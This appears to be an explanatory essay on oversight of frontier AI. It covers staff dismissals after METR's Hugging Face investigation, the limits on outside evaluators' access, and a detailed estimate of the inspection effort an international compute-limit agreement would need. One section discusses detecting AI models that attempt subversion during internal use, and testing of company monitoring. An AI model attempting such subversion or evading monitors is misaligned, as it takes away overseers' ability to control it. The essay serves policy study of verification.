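In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration.

The researchers focus on the evaluators' access in their accounts. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called that promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back. All three said the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what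 it wants.

Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that a company is retreating from a promise. The public evidence does not show whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, they are likely to make other employees more careful. An engineer who knows of a problem may now wait for an assessor to ask exactly the right question, which an assessor unaware of the problem has little reason to ask.

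### A small pool of evaluators

The same few organisations appear repeatedly. In the second half of 2026, METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, tested OpenAI's monitoring and agreed to assess its largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark model in May and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and had done joint research with OpenAI before it became an assessor.

A permanent programme would need far more evaluators than the present pilots do. If five leading companies each hosted a team of six all year round, that would take 30 full-time evaluators, almost as many people as the EU AI Office's whole safety team. Rules against conflicts of interest could make them harder to find. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. If such periods kept people who had worked inside one company from evaluating its rivals, each company would need a largely separate team.

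AI agents can do some of the evaluators' reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but someone has to check their work. Until they become more reliable, they will replace fewer human evaluators than one might expect from the number of pages they can process.

### Would more evaluators find more?

Extra evaluators would probably have helped in the Hugging Face investigation. The three researchers had far more material than they could read, so more people could have checked the AI agents' analysis and looked for messages the agents had misunderstood. But OpenAI also decided how many days the researchers could spend on site. These terms capped the effort the evaluators could put in, as treaty limits do for routine nuclear inspections.

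METR's new assessment is likely to be similar. A large training run produces an enormous number of transcripts, and METR can choose what to prioritize within that run. More staff would let it examine more transcripts. But the extra staff would find nothing about other training runs or about incidents in everyday use.

Suppose evidence of a violation is equally likely to be in any of four areas of a company's work. A team of six that is allowed to search only one area finds the evidence 80 percent of the time if it is there. Suppose also that doubling the effort in an area squares the chance of missing the evidence, as two equally good and independent searches would.

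| | One area open | All four areas open |
|---|---|---|
| 6 evaluators | 20% | 33% |
| 12 evaluators | 24% | 55% |

Doubling the team from six to twelve under the narrow terms adds 4 percentage points, while opening all four areas to the original six adds 13. As in the sampling model, wider access also makes extra staff more valuable. With all four areas open, the second six people add 22 points.

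Apollo's position in December resembled the upper left corner of this table. Six people working for four months can provide about 500 person-days, nearly sixteen times as many as were used in the summer pilot that found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. If Meinke's description of the scope is correct, Apollo mainly lacks permission to look at the other areas.

Narrow terms are a particular problem for the kind of claim Apollo set out to test. One of its four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would refute this, and Apollo might find one even with limited access. To support the claim, Apollo would have to examine a fair sample of all internal use, which records selected by the company would not provide.

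A small team could read such a sample. If one session in a thousand contained an attempt, a random sample of 3,000 sessions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Six people could read that many in four months if each read about six a day. They would need OpenAI's permission to draw the sample from the complete records, and they would have to recognise an attempt when they read one.

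## How many inspectors, and which powers, would an international AI agreement need?

No international agreement limits how much computation a company or state may use to train an AI model, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could verify compliance with one. Such an agreement might need fewer than a hundred inspectors or more than ten thousand. The number depends mainly on whether inspectors visit each data centre for a few days a year or stay there permanently, and on how small a data centre must be to be exempt from inspection.

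### What inspectors would have to check

Proposals usually measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Inspectors can work out how many operations a group of chips could have performed, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. The limit is strict, since developers trained several leading models of 2025 with slightly more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists three others with a fixed limit, at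 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

The table shows how long a group of Nvidia H100 AI chips would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

A forbidden training run would leave evidence in several places. The chips hold the half-trained model in their memory. The data centre needs large cooling equipment and, unlike an office, draws power steadily day and night. Sellers have records of who bought the chips, and the engineers know what they trained. Inspectors would have to use this evidence to check what the known chips are doing and to make sure nobody has hidden a large number of others.

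### Physical access in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart use the location of chips to illustrate how access can replace technology. In principle, a chip could prove where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delays would reveal its rough position. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers, so manufacturers would first have to make chips more secure. Inspectors could confirm the chips' location today by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

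Inspectors could also limit what the chips can be used for. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. So an agreement could allow 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to enter the building and check the equipment, but they would not need to read the company's code.

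Without such limits, inspectors would have to account for how the chips' time was used. The operator would declare every job, and inspectors would rerun some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. They would then check that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days on H100s, and a data centre with 10,000 of them provides 3.65 million chip-days a year. Inspectors would have to explain 99.7 percent of that time to rule out a single forbidden run spread over the year.

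Better verification technology would reduce both the number of inspectors an agreement needs and how much they need to see. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special verification hardware and installing it there.

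### Checking a random sample of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of catching a large training run by inspecting a random sample of chips. The sample needs to include only one chip from a forbidden run to expose it. In this scheme, each chip's built-in software saves, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The developer must produce training records that match each fingerprint, and inspectors check the records by repeating parts of the training.

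Shavit's worked example assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. A fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, so he calculates the chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit. If the illegal half takes 30 days, it occupies about 1,270 chips. Each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so about 1,210 of them will hold evidence by the end of the 30 days.

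The sampling formula for nuclear stores then gives about 19,000 checks a month for a 90 percent chance of detection, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the work would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

A lower limit requires many more inspectors, because the number of checks rises in proportion to the world's computing power and falls in proportion to the size of the run. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same scheme would need about 2,300 inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, twice the number in Shavit's example. If all of them were as fast as he assumed, the scheme would need almost 4,700 inspectors.

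Auditing one suspected company takes far less work. About 770 checks a year, less than a year's work for one inspector, would be enough to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP at a company with 100,000 H100s. But several companies could divide a run between them, especially if their government told them to, and each would then contribute too few chips for such an audit to find.

The scheme also assumes that inspectors know who owns every chip, that tampering leaves visible damage and that developers cannot forge training records. Shavit presented these as problems for further research and conceded that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

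Later proposals rely less on sampling. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring of every group of more than 16 H100s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world instead of examining individual chips. Inspectors would still have to work out from the recording whether the activity broke the rules.

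### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues keep chip logging as one of six largely independent layers. The table's last column follows from the strengths they describe for the other layers.

| Layer | How it works | How it can fail | What can compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip logs its own activity | The supplier or owner has tampered with the chip | Taps and sensors outside the chip |
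| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | Someone tampers with the device | Power readings, which do not depend on that data |
| Analog sensors | Power meters show whether the declared jobs add up to the total | The operator invents jobs that pass a partial rerun | Chip logs or taps, which show the actual work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people know, and they stay loyal | Hardware records |
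| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Staff lie well | Hardware records |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot check the evidence | An inspection that confirms the tip |

Suppose each of the six layers misses a violation half the time. If they fail independently, all six miss it about 1.6 percent of the time. But a government that can silence whistleblowers can also coach its staff for interviews and guard against spies. If the three layers that depend on people always fail together, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 6 percent. If the three hardware layers also reveal nothing, as may happen in a hidden data centre full of old, untracked chips, it rises to 50 percent.

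The layers that depend on people need little new technology, so states could start using them soon. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### A common inspectorate and two intelligence services

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would set up a technical body under an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Within 120 days, each member state would have to register every group of more than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. Inspectors would have continuous access to these facilities.

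A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They could examine the code and data but not remove storage devices. If the technical body could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. An operator would therefore gain little by obstructing inspectors, as long as its government enforced the rule.

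Both governments would also check each other with their own satellites, spies and intercepted communications, because neither would fully trust the common body. This intelligence would matter most if the council deadlocked. The council must approve challenge inspections, and both members must agree to its decisions, so it seems either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services.

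*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) suggests avoiding such deadlocks by having unusual computing activity automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. This could keep challenge inspections from going unused, as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state had requested one by 2025. However, a violator could try to keep its activity just below the trigger, and false alarms would take up inspectors' time.

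Combining a common body with inspectors from rival states is unusual. *Who Watches?*, an Uppsala University study of past arms control agreements, found that states inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 two-party verification arrangements. About half of the agreements among several states used an international body.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, and propose introducing it in stages. Belfield (2024) outlines a more gradual path in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would start by testing models and try out data-centre inspections only in its fifth phase. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to let inspectors in.

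### An estimate of the inspection effort

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still used a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s.

IAEA inspectors spend an average of about 11 days a year on each facility. If 280 inspectors share the agency's 14,000 field days, each spends about 50 days a year in the field and covers between four and five facilities. To keep one person at a site day and night, an inspectorate needs about five people, because a year has 1,095 eight-hour shifts and one person can work about 220 of them.

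| Arrangement | Inspectors for 335 sites | Inspectors for 1,325 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days a year at each site, as at the IAEA | 74 | 292 |
| Two resident inspectors, as at American nuclear power plants | 670 | 2,650 |
| One inspector always present | 1,675 | 6,625 |
| One American and one Chinese inspector always present | 3,350 | 13,250 |
| Thirty inspectors, as at Votkinsk | 10,050 | 39,750 |

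Thirty American inspectors lived next to the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every departing truck for one kind of missile. An inspector in a data centre would have a harder task, because the same chips can train a medical model or one that helps with cyberattacks.

These figures are only illustrative and could be far off. The site count is three years old and probably missed many company-owned and Chinese data centres. It also includes data centres without AI chips, which an inspector might rule out in a single visit. The IAEA's average comes from nuclear plants, and the agency's methods may not carry over to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of them one by one. The table also leaves out analysts at headquarters, who would probably do much of the work.

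The choice of threshold could change the result even more. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Visiting each of them for 11 days a year would take 2,200 to 6,600 inspectors. But under the draft agreement, the technical body could order states to consolidate their chips into fewer facilities. Moving the chips from 20,000 small data centres into 1,000 larger ones would reduce the number of inspectors needed from 4,400 to 220 if each facility were still visited for 11 days a year, though larger facilities would probably need longer visits.

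No calculation can settle how much uncertainty governments should accept. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, describes the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides disagreed over the number of inspections, and each side's figure was a political judgement about how much doubt it could tolerate. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

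### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres would fail before the other parts of an agreement. Satellites can recognise a site with 10,000 H100 chips by its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. An image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is one study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state deliberately conceals a site, inspectors cannot rule out its existence, even if it would hold 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

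How much hidden sites matter depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. A site with 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to recognise, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Even 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A higher limit would therefore be much easier to verify, but it would also allow more powerful models.

The proposers' main reply is that inspectors should follow the chips instead of searching for buildings. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three make the special memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, they would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement.

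Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that others could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. The gap would shrink once tracking began, because the chips usually stay in use for only a few years, but each year of delay adds more untracked chips.

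### Trade and military secrets

Inspectors in a data centre could come across a company's models, its customers' data or a government's military work. The fingerprints Shavit proposes would let inspectors check training without seeing the model. An owner who did not want foreigners in the building could remove the storage devices and send the sampled chips to a neutral site. Belfield describes another method, in which auditors send signals to random chips and learn only whether each chip is busy.

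These methods protect what is on the chips better than they protect the building that houses them. Scher and colleagues want states to consolidate their chips partly because other states could then disable them more easily if the agreement broke down. A government that fears attack would have reason to keep some chips elsewhere, even if it had no plan to train a forbidden model. The same trade-off between transparency and security makes Iran's refusal hard to interpret.

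The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This would make the agreement easier for armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept, but would weaken verification where a government could most easily hide a forbidden run.

### When smaller training runs become dangerous

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after three years a developer would need only 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a capability that now takes 10^24. Sixteen H100s could do that in 27 days instead of two years. To catch such a run by sampling chips, inspectors would need to make 27 times as many checks, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

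Scher and colleagues propose banning research into more efficient training and letting the technical body lower the limits. Inspectors would then have to monitor people as well as chips, by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and stationing auditors in the organisations most likely to break the ban. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a few researchers can develop an idea without a large building or unusual electricity use, so violations of the research ban would probably be harder to detect than large training runs.

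Shavit replies that the training runs of greatest concern may be the largest ones, which inspectors could still catch with few samples. This is a good answer if governments mainly want early warning of new capabilities, but it does not help them stop everyone from acquiring a particular dangerous capability, because that capability becomes cheaper to reach every year.

### Finding enough inspectors

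Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A small inspectorate could afford to compete, since paying 292 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $146 million a year. Paying 13,250 inspectors the same salary would cost $6.6 billion a year, and there might not be enough qualified people at any salary.

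Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous remote monitoring the main method and send inspectors mostly to investigate anomalies and make routine visits to the most important sites. They also warn against copying the chemical weapons inspectorate's seven-year limit on employment, which drives away experienced staff. Trained technicians can do many of the tasks, such as counting chips, checking seals and inspecting cables, but approving the code for a new training run requires an AI researcher.

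Scher and colleagues' research ban could ease the shortage, because it would put many AI researchers out of work and the technical body could hire some of them. They cite a precedent from 1994, when several governments set up a centre to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills to states seeking nuclear weapons.
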